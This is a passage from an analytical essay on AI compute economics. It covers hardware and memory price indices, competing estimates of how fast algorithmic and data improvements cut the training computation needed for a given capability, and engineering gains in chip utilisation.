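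Memory can change the hardware index even if it is a small share of spending. Suppose memory makes up 10% of the cost of a fixed basket of hardware, its price rises 4.5-fold, and the rest of the basket gets a third cheaper per FLOP. The Laspeyres index is 0.1 × 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.67 = 1.05, so the basket costs 5% more. Memory's real share now appears to be much larger. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage account for 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will account for 68% in 2027. Higher prices inflate these shares, so they are the wrong weights for a Laspeyres index, which uses shares from before the price rise.

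In early 2026, server makers raised AI server prices by more than their own costs had risen, according to SemiAnalysis. Some operators then delayed or abandoned new clusters, which kept machines off the rental market and pushed rents up further.

The hardware index rose, at least when it is based on rents. For a developer on one-year H100 contracts, P/K increased by 38% in five months, which cancelled nearly a year of progress at Epoch AI's rate. It is less clear whether purchase prices per unit of performance also rose, because Epoch AI's series ends in 2025. The rise in rents may not last, because The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden excess of supply in late November 2026.

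### What the official indices recorded

The official American price index for servers and other multi-user computers reflects almost none of this. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry*, it was 100 in February 2023 and 99.8 in May 2026. It had fallen by about 19% a year from the end of 2004 to the end of 2008, and by 4% a year in the 2010s. From October 2025 to May 2026 it did not change, while memory prices rose sharply and makers repriced their AI servers. The sample may contain few AI servers, or few producers may have reported new prices.

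Broader indices did show the increase. *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun, 2026) found that producer prices for semiconductors and other electronic components were 26% higher in April 2026 than a year before, the largest rise in data going back to 1984. Prices for computers and peripheral equipment rose by a record 7.8% in the year to February. In the national accounts, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' price index for computers sold to American buyers rose by a little over 1% during 2025, then at an annual rate of 13.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

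Much of this inflation is probably real. A gigabyte of memory is nearly the same product from one year to the next, so a matched-model index can track its price well. Accelerators change more, and the published methods do not appear to adjust their prices for quality. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has used hedonic regressions for desktop processors since January 2018 and for server processors since July 2018, according to its *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Server Microprocessors* (2018). Its *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors* (2024) lists desktop, notebook and server processors, but no accelerators.

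When the bureau can't value a change in quality, it uses the average price change of similar products, as it does for cloud services. In that case, if a producer replaces an H100 with a GB200, the gain in performance per dollar has no effect on the index. The producer index also covers only domestic output, while factories in Asia make most accelerators. The bureau's import index does use hedonic methods for computers. But Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues found that producer and import indices both show more inflation than consumer indices in fast-changing industries, which suggests that the producer and import indices miss improvements in quality.

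The omission has a large effect on measured investment. Inflation-adjusted spending on the chips that Epoch AI tracks rose by nearly two thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their combined peak performance more than tripled. A national accountant who divided that spending by the server index would record investment growing about as much as spending, and would miss almost all of the gain in performance per dollar.

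## How much less computation does the same capability need each year?

By most estimates for language models, F, the number of FLOPs a capability requires, falls about threefold a year or faster. The price of a peak FLOP falls much more slowly, by a factor of about 1.45 a year. But estimates of the annual fall in F range from less than twofold to several hundredfold.

Nearly all estimates of the yearly reduction come from records of released models. An analyst collects each model's release date, training computation and some measure of performance, then works out how much less computation later models needed for the same result. Researchers often report a halving time. If it is T months, the computation needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year, or 2.8 for a halving time of eight months.

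### Image recognition

The first widely cited estimate came from experiments by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown in 2020. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models*, they re-ran popular open-source image classifiers and found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) gives their rate as one doubling of efficiency every 16 months, or a 1.7-fold gain each year.

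Two years later, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to the records of about a hundred image classifiers. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* gives their estimate that the computation needed for the same performance halves every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. That is a 2.5-fold reduction each year, with a range of 1.4-fold to eightfold that includes the earlier result.

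### Language models from 2012 to 2023

*Algorithmic progress in language models* applied the same approach to text. Its starting point is a scaling law from 2022, which relates a model's loss L to its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the loss that no model can avoid. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data, and A, B, α and β are constants. Better methods enter the equation as if they made the model larger and the data more plentiful:

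Nₑ = N × exp(n(Y − Y₀)) and Dₑ = D × exp(d(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the publication date, Y₀ is a base year, and n and d are annual growth rates. The augmented law replaces N and D with the effective quantities Nₑ and Dₑ. Since training takes about 6ND FLOPs, effective compute grows at the rate n + d. For example, if effective parameters doubled every two years and effective data doubled every year, effective compute would double 1.5 times a year, and the FLOPs needed for a given loss would halve every eight months.

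The researchers gathered more than 400 models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. They measured performance as perplexity on one of three standard texts, two drawn from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. They had all the numbers the equation needs for 231 models. They then kept at most three models per paper, because near-duplicates would make the result look more precise than it is, which left about 180.

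The researchers tried around 90 reasonable ways to fit the law. Some versions let the exponents differ between the three texts, for example, and others let them change over time. To choose between versions, the researchers repeatedly fitted each one to all the models but one and checked how well it predicted the model left out. Their preferred version has separate values of A and B for each text but shares everything else. Another version predicted very slightly better, but it needed two more parameters and gave a different rate of progress for each text. In most versions, the researchers set E to zero because they could not estimate it precisely from the data.

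The preprint's preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the computation needed for the same capability falls 2.7-fold each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold. The estimate covers only pretraining, and it includes gains from better data because the equation can't separate the effect of better text from that of better use of the same text.

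A simpler check gives a slower rate. The later conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* compares two older models, Megatron-LM and ALiBi, with newer ones that matched them using less computation. The computation needed halved every 11.7 and 16.6 months, respectively, or fell about 2-fold and 1.7-fold a year. Both rates are within the statistical model's uncertainty, but each is based on only a few models.

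Shapley averaging attributes between 5% and 40% of the improvement in perplexity to better methods, depending on which two models are compared. From a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3, the share is only 7%. Nearly all of the contribution from better methods appears as more efficient use of data, but Anson Ho, one of the lead researchers, later wrote for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of it to more efficient use of parameters. The total, n + d, was much more stable than either part.

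### Why the published interval changed

The preprint abstract of *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the computation needed for the same capability halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The NeurIPS abstract also gives eight months, but with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Lowering the confidence level should narrow an interval, so something else must have widened it.

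| Version | Preferred specification | Several specifications pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 8.4 months (4.5–14.3) | 7.8 months (1.5–17.6) |
| NeurIPS | 6.1 months (3.3–11.3) | 7.5 months (1.7–22.5) |

The preprint's headline interval comes from the preferred specification alone, while the interval in the conference abstract pools the results of many specifications. Pooling explains most of the difference in width, although Ho attributes it to updated data. The preprint had already reported a pooled interval almost as wide as the conference paper's, but not in its abstract. The new fit changed the preferred estimate from 8.4 months to 6.1, but its interval stayed about as wide in proportion. The conference paper gives the confidence level of the same pooled interval as 95% in the text and 90% in the abstract.

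The pooled interval reflects the uncertainty better than the narrower one, because nobody knows which specification is right. But its fast end is hard to believe. A halving time of 1.7 months means a 133-fold fall in the computation needed each year, and the researchers say they are sceptical of it. The abstract rounds 1.7 months up to 2, which reduces the annual fall to 64-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the study's result as roughly 2-fold to 6-fold a year, which matches the preprint's narrower interval and so leaves out the uncertainty about the specification.

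### When better laboratories choose different run sizes

The augmented scaling law assumes that every developer in a given year has equally good methods. Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) points out that this assumption is false and can bias the result. Developers choose how much computation to use after seeing how well their methods work, so the quality of their methods is probably related to the size of their runs.

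To see which way the bias goes, suppose that models are so large that only data limits the loss, and set E to zero. The true relationship is then

ln L = ln B − β ln D − βd(Y − Y₀) − βε

where ε measures how much better a developer uses data than the average developer that year. The fitted equation has no ε. Let g be the annual growth rate of datasets, and let s be the amount by which ε rises when a developer's ln D is one unit above the norm for its year. With enough data, Whitfill's derivation implies that

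estimated β = β(1 + s)
estimated d = (d − gs) / (1 + s)

If developers with better methods also use more data, s is positive. The regression then attributes some of the improvement from better methods to dataset size, so its estimate of β is too high. Because datasets have also grown over time, it attributes some of the progress over time to larger datasets too, so its estimate of d is too low. If developers with better methods use less data, both errors reverse. For example, if the true d is 0.5 and g is 1, the estimated d is 0.25 when s is 0.2 and 0.875 when s is −0.2.

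The sign of s isn't obvious. A company with good data engineers may be better at both collecting data and using it. But a company whose methods already let it beat its rivals with a modest dataset has less reason to pay for a larger one. Whitfill simulated both cases using the actual dataset sizes and dates from the language-model study. A true rate of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when the correlation between quality and dataset size was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much developers differ in quality, which Whitfill had to assume.

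Whitfill also offers some evidence about the size of the bias. In experiments that hold methods fixed, β is about 0.37, whereas the language-model study estimates it at about 0.04. Because the rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, this suggests that the study may overstate progress by a factor of nine. The factor applies to the logarithmic growth rate, so correcting for it would reduce a threefold annual fall in required computation to a 1.13-fold fall.

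Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and selection alone probably can't explain the gap. For selection alone to produce an estimated β of 0.04, s would have to be about −0.89, which by the formulas above would also have inflated the estimate of d, the rate of progress over time. The study's estimate of d is roughly 0.9. If datasets grew 2.5-fold a year, the average in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the true d would be about −0.7, meaning that developers' efficiency with data halved every year, which is absurd.

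A more ordinary explanation is that the study set E to zero. Suppose a model has a loss of 3, of which limited data accounts for 0.3. With a β of 0.37, doubling the data cuts the 0.3 by 23% but the whole loss by only 2%. A fit without E would therefore give a β of about 0.03. It would also shrink the effect of time in about the same proportion, so the ratio that determines the rate of progress would barely change. The selection problem is real, but comparing the exponents is poor evidence that it is ninefold.

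In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho accepts that developers differ and calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho still thinks progress of several-fold a year is likely, partly because different estimation methods agree on it. That agreement is weak support, since Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate from released models, and the methods could share the same bias. Ho also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same training computation, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Differences between laboratories matter less here because both models come from OpenAI, although gpt-oss-20b may have learned from the company's stronger models.

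The best direct evidence comes from a regression that accounts for differences between developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, depended on training computation, release period and developer for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The computation needed for a given score fell 7.5-fold between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the computation needed fell roughly 3.4-fold a year.

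Microsoft's models used computation about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's 2.3 times as efficiently. Developers of larger models appeared to be less efficient, which would make estimates that ignore differences between developers overstate the rate of progress, but this pattern was not statistically significant. The regression removes only lasting differences between companies. Among models from the same developer, after allowing for release date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were still 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, so selection within companies could still be substantial.

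### Estimates from the capability scale

Ho and colleagues repeated the exercise with their capability scale in place of loss. They assume that

Cₘ = k ln Fₘ + b

where Cₘ is a model's capability, Fₘ its training FLOPs and b the quality of its methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the FLOPs needed for a fixed capability fall by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

Estimating k, the effect of computation alone, is hard because later models have both more computation and better methods. If k were estimated from a line through all the models, it would include some of the methods' effect. Ho and colleagues avoided this by comparing models of different sizes within the same family, which share a training recipe. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives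 a sixfold annual fall in F.

The estimate depends heavily on which model family is used to measure k, the effect of additional computation on capability. The first Llama models give a k of 0.18, which implies that the computation needed falls fivefold each year, and Llama 2 gives 0.20, which implies a fourfold fall. Llama 3.1 gives only 0.12. If computation helps that little, better methods must explain more of the progress, so the estimate rises to 20-fold. The confidence intervals for the three families together run from 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold.

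The main estimate excludes models that were probably distilled from stronger ones, but including them lowers it only from sixfold to fivefold. Estimating k from all the models at once, despite the bias, gives 2.7-fold. A regression of capability on both computation and release date gives 20-fold, with an interval of 7-fold to 40-fold. These last two methods both use models from many developers, but their results differ by a factor of seven because computation and release date rise together, and we can't tell from the data how much each contributed.

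Ho and colleagues also tried a direct method that does not use k. They grouped models into narrow bands of capability and, within each band, fitted a line through successive models that used less computation than any before them. In ten bands, the computation needed fell between twofold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold. Each band had only six to twelve models, and because the bands overlap, the ten estimates amount to far fewer than ten independent measurements.

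Over short periods this method can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training computation. If that monthly rate continued for a year, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

### Catching up with last year's models

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group focused on the dangers of advanced AI, used the line-fitting method to measure how quickly other developers can match a capability once somebody has reached it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) summarises the result. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training computation with scores on an index of ten benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis, for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several index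 scores, he fitted a line through the models that set a new low for the computation used to reach that score.

The median line fell 16-fold a year. An average of the logarithmic slopes, weighted by Scher's judgement of each line's reliability, gave about 60-fold. Each line passes through at most eight models, and some through only two. The average includes the steepest line, for an index score of 45, which implies a fall of almost 30,000-fold a year.

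Choosing the models with the least computation also makes the method sensitive to errors. If two models eight months apart define a line, and the computation estimate for the later one is five times too low, the annual rate will be too high by a factor of 5^(12/8), or about 11. An unusually inefficient first model also inflates the rate, because almost any successor looks like a large improvement.

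Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the capability scale, objected that the results came mainly from two such models, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1. When Scher removed them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted that this objection was wrong, but still considered the method unreliable because its results varied so much. Scher's overall estimate, which also draws on other studies, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

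In the results of Mertens and colleagues, the measured fall in computation depends heavily on which developers are in the sample. Among the major developers they studied, the smallest amount of computation that reached a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over about two years. When they added small developers, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. According to the regression on the same data, typical efficiency improved by less than tenfold.

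### What the estimates measure

In the February 2026 review, Ho's best guess for progress in methods and data was about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. The estimate covers all training computation, including post-training. Ho admits that the figure might change from one day to the next, and notes that it awkwardly implies that DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, is about a million times as efficient, even though the two designs are not very different.

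Intervals in the table are 95% confidence intervals unless it says otherwise.

| Estimate | Models from | Fixed target | Method | Post-training | Annual fall in FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy | Re-running models | Not applicable | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012 onwards | ImageNet performance | Scaling law | Not applicable | 2.5× (1.4–8) |
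| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, preprint | 2012–2023 | Loss on standard texts | One scaling law | Excluded | 2.7× (1.8–6.4) |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, NeurIPS | 2012–2023 | Loss on standard texts | Many scaling laws | Excluded | 3.0× (1.4–133) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | MMLU-Pro score | Regression with developer effects | In scores, not in FLOPs | About 3.4× |
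| Ho and colleagues, main | To 2025 | Capability scale | k from three model families | In scores, mostly not in FLOPs | 6× (1–50 across families) |
| Ho and colleagues, direct | To 2025 | Band on capability scale | Lines through efficient models | In scores, mostly not in FLOPs | 10× (range 2–400) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Score on benchmark index | Lines through efficient models | In scores, mostly not in FLOPs | 16× or 60× |
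| Epoch AI, Ho's judgement | Recent | General capability | Judgement | Included | 10× (80%: 2–50) |

The slow and fast estimates can both be right because they measure different things. Epoch AI's review lists a roughly tenfold gain from the first reasoning models on difficult science and mathematics questions. A series based on loss would show none of this gain. Benchmark scores include such gains, but public estimates of training FLOPs mostly leave out computation used in post-training. If a developer moves computation from pretraining to post-training, F appears to fall even if the total stays the same.

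The estimates also follow different models. A regression measures the improvement of a typical model, while Scher's lines follow the model trained with the least computation at each capability level, which may have been distilled from a stronger one. Ho and colleagues' main estimate follows the most capable models and is meant to exclude distilled ones, so it comes closest to the F in the cost identity for a developer at the frontier. But it is based on so few model families that the sixfold figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Scher's estimate is just as rough and applies to developers who are catching up.

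Later work has often ignored these differences. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools the rates for image recognition and language-model pretraining with one derived from the price of using models, and treats all three as measurements of one underlying rate. They are similar, at 0.92 to 1.17 a year in logs, but they cover different periods and products, so their agreement may be a coincidence.

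*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a single range for the yearly fall in the computation a capability needs, from 3-fold to 60-fold. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOPs today would take about 10²⁵ after two years at the slow rate and 3 × 10²² at the fast one. A regulator worried about small developers copying a dangerous model needs the catch-up rate rather than the frontier rate.

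## Do algorithmic gains depend on scale and data?

Most estimates of the fall in F assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by trying to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain up to 2023 that *Algorithmic progress in language models* extrapolated. They compared older and newer methods in small runs and could account for less than a hundredth of that gain.

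### What the small experiments explain

The tests of single components used a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and a target loss of 5.3. The two largest savings came from the AdamW optimiser, a rule for adjusting the parameters after each batch, and from rescaling the numbers before each layer's calculation instead of after it. Each cut the compute needed to reach the target loss by a factor of nearly two. A newer way of marking each token's position cut it by a factor of 1.44 and a newer activation function by a factor of 1.17, while the choice of learning-rate schedule changed it by less than 5%.

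These savings overlap. Restoring four older components at once increased the computation needed by a factor of only 1.33, although multiplying their separate effects gives 3.43.

The whole change from an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time, to a modern Transformer cut the training compute needed at this scale by a factor of 6.3. From other studies, Gundlach and colleagues included factors of about 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers. Multiplied together, these come to about 60, which leaves a factor of more than 350 unexplained. Larger estimates tend to come from the papers that introduced each method, and later comparisons usually found smaller savings.

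### Two changes whose savings grow

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of eight sizes each on web text and fitted a curve to each design's best results:

L = 1.9 + A / Cᵃ

Here C is training computation in FLOPs, 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid, and A and a are constants for each design. Suppose a Transformer trained with C FLOPs matches an LSTM trained with G × C. The two curves then imply that

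G = k × C^(a(Transformer)/a(LSTM) − 1)

where k is a constant. If the exponents are equal, the saving G is the same at every scale. If the Transformer's is larger, G grows with C. In the first version of the study, G was 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOPs and 26 at about 3 × 10¹⁶. The exponents barely changed when the researchers swapped optimisers or put the four older components back into the Transformer, so those savings do look independent of scale.

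The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divided computation between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised them to use most of any extra computation for larger models. In 2022 DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found that developers should increase parameters and training tokens about equally. Kaplan's team had gone wrong partly because it tested small models and left some of their parameters out of the count.

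The formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use imply that a developer with 10²³ FLOPs would train a model with 220 billion parameters on 75 billion tokens under the older rule, and one with 15 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens under the newer rule. A developer following the newer rule could match the older model's loss with about a seventh of the compute. At 10²⁰ FLOPs the two rules give almost the same result, which helps explain why nobody noticed the mistake in the older rule sooner.

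For the largest models of 2023, which the study puts at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 725, and the rebalancing reduces it by a further factor of 3.7. All other changes, including mixture of experts, contribute a factor of 2.6. Together, these changes reduce compute about 6,930-fold, or 2.23-fold a year from 2012. Gundlach and colleagues attribute close to 90% of this gain, measured in logs, to the first two changes, which depend on scale.

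Algorithmic gains would have been much smaller for a developer whose compute budget never grew. Using the study's figures, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares a 21,400-fold gain by 2025 for developers who kept up with the largest runs with a 155-fold gain at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Nearly all of the smaller gain comes from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, so a developer who stayed at that scale and already used Transformers would have gained far less than 155-fold.

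### Extending the line to 10²³ FLOPs

None of the training runs behind these totals used more than 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress*, the review in which Anson Ho put overall progress at about tenfold a year, calls the extrapolation to 10²³ heroic and notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷. Even at the second of the two points, an LSTM needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs to match a Transformer trained with 3 × 10¹⁶, or 26 times as many. That is more than any of the LSTM runs used, so the LSTM's side of the comparison appears to come from the fitted curve rather than from a run.

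Small errors grow quickly when extrapolated this far. The two points imply that G rises in proportion to C^0.42, which gives a saving of about 14,000 at 10²³ FLOPs. That figure would be 3,300 if the true saving at the second point were 20 instead of 26, and 58,000 if it were 34.

The study's own revision shows the same sensitivity. It raises the two savings to 7.9 and 29, the figures given earlier, but lowers the total for 2023 from 6,930 to 3,360. The total falls because the gap between the curves starts wider but grows more slowly, and its growth affects the total far more than its starting width.

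Other studies give the line some support over a shorter distance. At the scale of the largest runs in 2017, the line gives a saving of about a factor of 91. *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes a factor of 60 to the same change, and another study estimated a factor of 20 to 50 at around 10¹⁹ FLOPs. These estimates are somewhat lower than 91 but well above 6.3, so the saving almost certainly grows with scale. A study of speech models also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do.

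Beyond that, the evidence is limited. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but very little time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might have narrowed the gap. The experiments also used passages of only 128 tokens, which probably hides some of the Transformer's advantage on long texts.

Gundlach and colleagues may also be wrong to give mixture of experts a constant factor of two. Forethought cites two later studies that found larger savings, sevenfold at 10²² FLOPs in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other, and in both the saving grew with scale. The studies disagree widely about the size of the saving, but if they are right that it grows, this recent method is also scale-dependent, and only part of the growth in its advantage over the LSTM comes from the older change of design.

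### Old-scale and new-scale indices

A price index can't avoid this problem by measuring more carefully, because the two savings answer different questions. Take the two points from the first version as exact, and spread the change from LSTM to Transformer over the five years from 2012 to 2017:

| | Old scale: loss of 5.3 | New scale: loss of 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs with an LSTM | 6.3 × 10¹⁵ | 7.8 × 10¹⁷ |
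| FLOPs with a Transformer | 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Saving | 6.3-fold | 26-fold |
| Index for F (LSTM = 100) | 16 | 4 |
| Annual fall in F | 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold |

As with old and new capability targets, the old-scale index resembles a Laspeyres index, and the new-scale index resembles a Paasche index. But here the two would differ even if nobody changed what they bought, because the new method is better suited to large runs.

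The Fisher-style average of the two savings is 12.8. By the formula for G, this is the saving for a Transformer trained with 5.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, so averaging only replaces the two stated scales with an unstated one between them.

The choice also affects the share of the gain attributed to algorithms. Suppose a developer goes from the LSTM with a loss of 5.3 to the Transformer with a loss of 4.4. Its physical computation rises 4.8-fold. Measured by the computation an LSTM would need to reach each loss, its effective compute rises 124-fold, and algorithms account for 68% of that rise in logs. Measured by what a Transformer would need, effective compute for the same two models rises only 30-fold, and the algorithmic share is 54%. An algorithmic rate therefore means little unless the analyst states the scale and the method it is measured against.

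### The case that the progress is in the data

Gundlach and colleagues designed their experiments on LSTMs and Transformers to exclude gains from better data. They trained every model on the same collection of web pages, and they note that loss is a poor way to compare datasets because it depends on the text used to measure it.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is data progress. As Epoch AI summarises the case, developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, much of it aimed at tasks they want models to do well. They also pay a lot for data. Surge AI, a data supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion. That spending shows that developers expect better data to help, but not how many FLOPs it saves.

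Ho finds the argument from synthetic data and distillation the strongest. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the training computation, a 33-fold gain if we leave out the computation used to train the teacher. If the teacher took 100 units of computation and the student 3, the two together took 103, so distillation saved nothing unless somebody needed the teacher anyway. If ten students share the teacher, each one takes 13 units, including 10 for the teacher, and the saving is about eightfold.

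Ho notes that models kept improving over the past year although training computation grew little. Unlike methods that pay off only in larger runs, better data could explain this. But some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress, so Ho isn't convinced that data explains everything.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly divides the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into factors of 6 for hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for better data. On a log scale, better data accounts for a third of the whole fall and 56% of the part due to learning algorithms and data. The factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, not measurements.

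### Filtering helps less as runs grow

Researchers have measured filtering better than any other part of data progress. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study by researchers at Apple, used over 500 models trained with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOPs. The researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to example questions from ten benchmarks and normally kept the top tenth of the text. To reach the same benchmark score, models trained on this text needed 4.7 times less computation than models trained on the whole collection and 2.1 times less than models trained on a leading filtered dataset.

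Much of this gain depends on which benchmarks the documents are chosen to match. Models trained this way did best on the ten benchmarks but were weaker in broader abilities. When the researchers chose documents to match 39 other benchmarks instead, the models still did at least as well on the original ten as models trained on existing filtered datasets. So some of the benefit is general, but an index based on the ten benchmarks would also include the specialised part.

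The best filter also became looser as runs grew, keeping the top 3% of the text at 10²⁰ FLOPs and the top 30% at 10²³. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) had already found a similar pattern for models trained on images and captions. A filter that kept a tenth of the data helped in short runs, but in long runs each example was repeated about 32 times, and the models did worse than those trained on all the data.

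In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) sampled 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and compared the unfiltered sample with five filtered versions. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text looked unlikely to beat four of the five filtered versions, however long the model trained. Models with 330 million or more parameters did best on the unfiltered text if they trained for long enough. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

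Developers still have reason to filter now. Mohri and colleagues predict that the full archive of 240 trillion tokens would beat one standard filtered version only at around 10³⁰ FLOPs, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs. Like the LSTM prediction, this one extrapolates far beyond the evidence, since their largest sample was 10 billion tokens. They still expect filtering to matter wherever computation is scarce. But all three studies suggest that small runs usually overstate how much filtering saves in large ones. The Transformer is the opposite case, because small runs understate how much it saves at larger scales.

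### Crossing methods with data

To separate the effects of better methods and better data, an experimenter needs at least four sets of training runs: old methods on old data, new methods on old data, old methods on new data, and new methods on new data. The effects are independent if the separate savings multiply to the joint saving. Otherwise, the experimenter can measure how much they overlap and divide the joint saving between them by taking a Shapley average, which averages each one's contribution over the two orders in which the changes could be made.

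In 2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* did this on a larger grid, combining seven model recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025. It used the same tokenizer throughout, tuned the learning rates, and scored the models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The annual factors are 1.51 for data and 1.24 for recipes.

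The joint saving was 1.57-fold a year, which comes to about 15-fold over six years:

| | 2019 data | 2025 data |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 recipe | 1 | 12.0 |
| 2025 recipe | 3.7 | about 15 |

The researchers describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding an effect for each recipe to an effect for each dataset explains 88% of the variation in scores. But independent savings would multiply to a factor of 44, and the combined saving was only a factor of 15. An additive formula can fit most of the 49 combinations well and still be badly wrong about the combination of the newest recipe and the newest data. Each combination was also run only once, so noise may explain part of the difference.

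If both separate savings start from the 2019 baseline, as the table assumes, data accounts for 92% of the joint saving in logs when counted first and 52% when counted last. The average of the two, its Shapley value, is 72%. Data's share is more than half in either order, which supports Millidge at this scale, but the size of that share is uncertain.

The result may not hold for frontier models, which use millions of times more computation. The study's data gains came mainly from better selection of web text, and the evidence on filtering suggests that such gains shrink in larger runs. Many of the recipe changes were meant to keep large runs stable, which matters little at 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Both effects would reduce data's share of the gains at the frontier. Synthetic data and expert-written examples, which the study didn't test, could raise it.

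The choice of benchmarks also matters here. Models trained on The Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse on these English multiple-choice questions than models trained on GPT-2's older web pages. A programming test would probably have ranked the two datasets differently.

A better experiment would repeat the four corner combinations at two or more much larger scales, with a broader measure of capability. Some combinations might produce no result, because a recipe that can't complete a large run has no cost to compare with the new recipe's. The researchers' version of the GPT-3 recipe was already unstable when they trained it on the Pile.

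## How large are the engineering gains?

With better engineering, a training run needs fewer machine-hours for the same FLOPs. In the cost identity, this is a rise in utilisation, U, the share of the chips' peak rate that goes to useful computation. U can't exceed 100%, and some large runs were already near 50% by 2022, so their utilisation can at most roughly double. Small runs started lower and gained more. For models that match GPT-2, utilisation probably rose by a factor of 2 to 4.5 from 2019 to 2026.

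### The same FLOPs in less time

A kernel is a program that carries out one step of the calculation on an accelerator. Many steps do so little arithmetic on each byte that the chip mostly waits for its memory. By Nvidia's specification, an H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it needs to perform nearly 300 operations per byte to reach its ordinary 16-bit peak. A step that reads a 16-bit number, performs ten operations on it and writes back the result does only 2.5 operations per byte, which keeps the chip below 1% of its peak. If two such steps follow each other, an engineer can fuse them into one kernel that keeps the intermediate number on the chip. This halves the memory traffic and the time without changing the arithmetic.

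FlashAttention applies this idea to attention, the step in which a Transformer relates tokens to each other. If attention took 30% of the training time and FlashAttention makes it three times as fast, the whole run becomes only 1.25 times as fast.

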